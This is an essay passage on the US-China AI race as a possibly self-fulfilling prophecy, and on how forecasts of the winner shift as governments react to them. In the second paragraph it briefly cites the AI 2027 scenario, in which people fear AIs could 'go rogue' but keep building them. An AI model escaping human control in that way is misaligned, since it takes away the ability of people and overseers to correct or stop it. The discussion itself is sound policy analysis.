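Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. If American officials believe that China is racing to AGI, they may restrict chips and spend more on AI. Chinese officials may see those measures as an attempt to hold China back, and respond by starting the race that the Americans feared.

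The *AI 2027* scenario depicts a later stage of this process. In a passage quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, people worry that AIs could "go rogue" but keep building stronger ones because they think they would otherwise "catastrophically lose to China". Real executives have made a milder version of this argument. ABC News reported that they cited competition with Chinese companies as a key reason for urgency while warning of a possible catastrophe. Sam Altman rejected part of that reasoning in September, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

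There is only weak evidence that the race is self-fulfilling. China first committed to "exploring" paths to AGI in its five-year plan of March 2026, after the AI Action Plan and the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project. DeepSeek's success could explain that commitment just as well. DeepSeek's founder was aiming for AGI before the commission made its proposal, so American talk of a race didn't create his ambition.

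Forecasts of the winner can also become wrong because countries react to them. Suppose forecasters correctly give China a 20% chance, and the United States responds by racing, which cuts the chance to 12%. The original forecast is now too high. A forecast of an easy American win could instead raise China's chance if it made the US government complacent.

Forecasters could reduce this problem by asking separate questions for different policies, such as who would reach AGI first if both countries slowed down and who would if neither did. Officials could then compare the odds instead of treating a single number as a reason to race.
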